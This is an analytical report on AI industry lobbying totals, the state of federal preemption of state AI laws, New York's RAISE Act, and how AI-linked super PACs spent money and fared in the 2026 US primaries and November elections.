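### How much the industry spent on lobbying

Published totals for AI lobbying differ because they measure different things. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* gives figures that total almost $38 million for four organisations in the last quarter of that year: $17.96 million for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, $9.93 million for the Business Roundtable, $6.5 million for Meta and $3.35 million for Google. The Legis1 figures cover everything these organisations lobbied on, including taxes and trade.

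Federal disclosure forms make it hard to tell how much an organisation spent lobbying on AI. Each organisation reports one total for the quarter and lists the subjects it lobbied on, without dividing the money among them. Any dollar figure for AI alone therefore depends on how someone chooses to divide the total.

Tanglis and O’Grady, writing for Public Citizen, searched House disclosures for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres, and found 3,570 lobbyists who reported working on at least one of them in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Because many lobbyists work for several companies, Tanglis and O’Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same three years, and corporations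 and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them.

These counts give a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year the same weight as one who worked on nothing else, and they omit anyone who lobbied for data centres under the heading of "energy infrastructure". They also include hospitals, banks and manufacturers, many of which may have had no view on preemption. Disclosures don't cover public advertising like Build American AI's.

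Congress passed no general law on AI in 2025, which suited companies that wanted none, but the same companies failed twice to get the one law they did want, which would have blocked state AI laws. Tanglis and O'Grady argue that the industry's lobbying has held back federal regulation of AI. The year's events fit the narrower claim that lobbying can help block a bill in Congress, which takes far less support than passing one.

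### Where preemption stands in late 2026

A year after the executive order, no federal statute preempts state AI laws. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal policy could implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's original act. EPIC answered that the commission had no authority to preempt such laws. The White House also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah to drop state bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

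Bills in Congress began to pair limits on state AI laws with federal rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. Their next bill, July's FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents, and it would stop states from adding obligations only in those areas. It would leave in place state laws on protecting minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone.

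The Senate moved more slowly. Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz’s Hands Now*, drawing on Politico's reporting, said that Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, agreed with the White House to put a moratorium into a group of online safety bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft from Senate negotiators that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that two weeks later Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar acknowledged that their AI safety talks had stalled, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

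Democrats then won both chambers. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. This would give the industry a national standard but not the uniformity it had asked for, since New York and California could still go further. Trump could also veto any such bill, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that threat to push the new Congress towards lighter rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the midterms.

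## What did the money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first opponent because he co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly. The act is one of the state laws that a preemption statute would override. Bores was running for Congress in the 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the party's primary usually decides who represents it. The two AI networks spent more on that primary than on any other race in 2026.

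### What became of the RAISE Act

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans. It would also have barred them from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reported fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

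Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, but only after the legislature agreed to changes. She had objected that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The deal cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that developers must disclose a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. A March 2026 amendment brought the law closer to California's and defined large developers by revenue instead of the computing power they use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, *New York Finalizes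 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes.

Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the modified one, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. AI companies had therefore avoided the steepest fines six months before the primary.

### The attack on Bores

On 17 November 2025, the heads of Leading the Future accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report. Bores was far from leading a crowded field. Weigel wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that the group had chosen its first target "and missed", because the attack gave an obscure candidate a powerful enemy to run against. Bores told Weigel that the group's donors sounded "terrified"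 of him.

Other evidence supports Bores's claim that the attack helped him. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was on Bores's side, but WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, also found that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. Some of that advertising supported him, and much of it came from donors responding to the attack.

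Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote on 23 June. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

Lasher's win is weak evidence that Leading the Future's money worked. He was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he once worked for. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher told the two AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and that he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Asked about the result, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework.

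The attack may still have lost Bores votes by reducing the support he gained from the publicity. But his allies outspent his attackers by more than two to one, so the race doesn't show how a candidate without such allies would do. Their spending may have hurt him too. Schlossberg told him that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and other rivals called him a pawn.

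Brad Carson of Public First said before the vote that Lasher was very good on AI and that "we win either way". If so, his network spent more than $13 million on a choice between two acceptable candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, a claim it could not make after the vote.

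### Why the totals for the race differ

News reports' estimates of the AI money in this primary range from $21 million to $29 million. Four groups account for most of it. The figures for the first two come from Citation Needed, the third from WYSU, and the fourth from Campaign Finance Dashboard, an unofficial copy of FEC data.

| Group | Position on Bores | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against | $8.2 million |
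| Public First, through Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back, launched by Chris Larsen | For | $3.3 million |
| A separate super PAC whose largest listed donor works at Anthropic | For | $1.8 million |

The two main networks spent a total of $21.4 million, close to the $21.3 million that Sledge (2026) reported in The Intercept article *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Adding the fourth group gives $23.2 million, which is probably how NPR arrived at "more than $23 million" from groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. All four together spent $26.5 million, close to Rogelberg's $27 million. NPR's highest figure, $29 million, covers AI and technology groups generally, so it must include others.

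### What the advertisements said

An early advertisement against Bores warned that AI laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that the network then spent $1 million on an advertisement attacking him for his past work at Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. Bores says he left the company over its work on immigration enforcement, a subject that matters to Manhattan Democrats.

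Many advertisements elsewhere didn't mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Leading the Future's money paid for a Utah advertisement saying that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas one calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Gober advertisement mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 showing it before he won his primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

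Public First did the same. In Texas, its committees ran one advertisement for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another for the Democrat Colin Allred, with opposite messages about Trump and no mention of AI. Carson had argued that a campaign about AI would favour his side because the public shared its views, but his network did not always campaign on AI.

Both sides had a practical reason to talk about issues other than AI. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, even though its importance to voters had risen faster than any other issue's. Leading the Future had another reason to avoid the subject, because 57% of voters in a March NBC News poll said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Some voters may have chosen Gober because he sounded loyal to Trump, so his win doesn't show that the public wants light AI regulation.

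### Why so little went to close races in November

Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than two-fifths of it on the Bores race. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while its network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts the final figure at about $10 million, mostly for safe seats.

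Sledge's sources thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, which supports his view of the public mood.

Outside groups also have an ordinary tactical reason to spend early. The parties' own super PACs rarely put large sums into primaries, as Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) explains, so a million dollars from an outside group matters more there than in a close November race. This can explain why a network would favour primaries, but not why Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. In July, Axios had thought the biggest spending might still lie ahead.

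Leading the Future and Public First fell well short of their planned spending of $100 million and $50 million, respectively, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Citation Needed records $37.6 million in independent expenditures by Leading the Future and, as of 22 October, $23.3 million by Public First. These figures exclude the nonprofits' issue advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

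Sledge also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules.

### The results in November

By the morning after the vote, the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called, according to Molly White, who writes Citation Needed. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White reports that the groups had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

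Those numbers combine crypto and AI spending, and crypto accounts for most of the money. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. AI groups spent only about $7 million across six of the nine defeats. About $2 million of that came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, which backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas.

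Leading the Future's worst result was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." White first reported nearly $4.1 million in AI money behind Graham, Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and Citation Needed now lists $5.2 million, probably because late filings kept arriving. Some of it paid for Graham's primary runoff, which she won. The network had also spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in a North Carolina primary, and she lost to the Democrat Don Davis in November. These were the only two competitive races White could already call in which Leading the Future had spent money.

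Stan wrote, citing a tally by Fortune, that most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, but Republicans were losing close races everywhere. Yglesias (2026) noted in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country had moved a little more than four points further towards Democrats than public information had suggested. A swing that size could have beaten Graham even if data centres had not been an issue. The nickname shows only that Andrews thought the subject would hurt her opponent.

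### The dispute over win rates

The industry groups usually reply that most of their candidates won. A spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake, which Leading the Future copied, gave the most precise figures, saying Fairshake had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. These add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from the spokesman's count. Fairshake could have lost every competitive race and still reported a success rate of 80%. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost, because it spent far more on close races than on safe ones.

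The same thing would happen with Leading the Future, which spent in 50 races. Kovacevich pointed out that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. Graham received 14% of the network's money, but her defeat would make up only 2% of its record. Bores's defeat would count as a success, even though the winner had co-sponsored the same law.

Public First does badly on the same test. By 22 October, it had spent 56% of its money on Bores. It had also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. About 61% of the network's spending went on these two losing candidates. Its record in November alone was better. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, and $263,000 in the primary on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was re-elected.

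Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Evans was a Republican incumbent in a swing district in a very good year for Democrats, so Public First deserves little more credit for his defeat than Leading the Future does for Bores's.

### Seats and votes

As with Fairshake, winning the seat was only part of the aim. White told NPR that one junior member would have little effect on AI law and that the spending was "about sending a message to other candidates". A week before the primary, Bores similarly wrote in The Nation that every other politician would learn from the result whether anyone could put any check on AI.

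The spending didn't obviously scare politicians. Lasher kept his positions. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day that Bores lost. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Mallory McMorrow proposed taxing AI companies' output to pay for apprenticeships, according to The New Republic. But these examples include only politicians who spoke up. The spending was meant to make legislators cautious, and one who quietly decided not to introduce a bill would leave no record.

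Votes in the new Congress will be better evidence, though still hard to interpret. In 2024, Fairshake helped elect Senators Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, and both later voted for the crypto industry's main bill. The money may have influenced them, or Fairshake may have chosen them because they already tended to agree with it. Leading the Future also picks candidates who say they agree with it, so their votes for a lenient federal law would not show that its money had changed anyone's mind.
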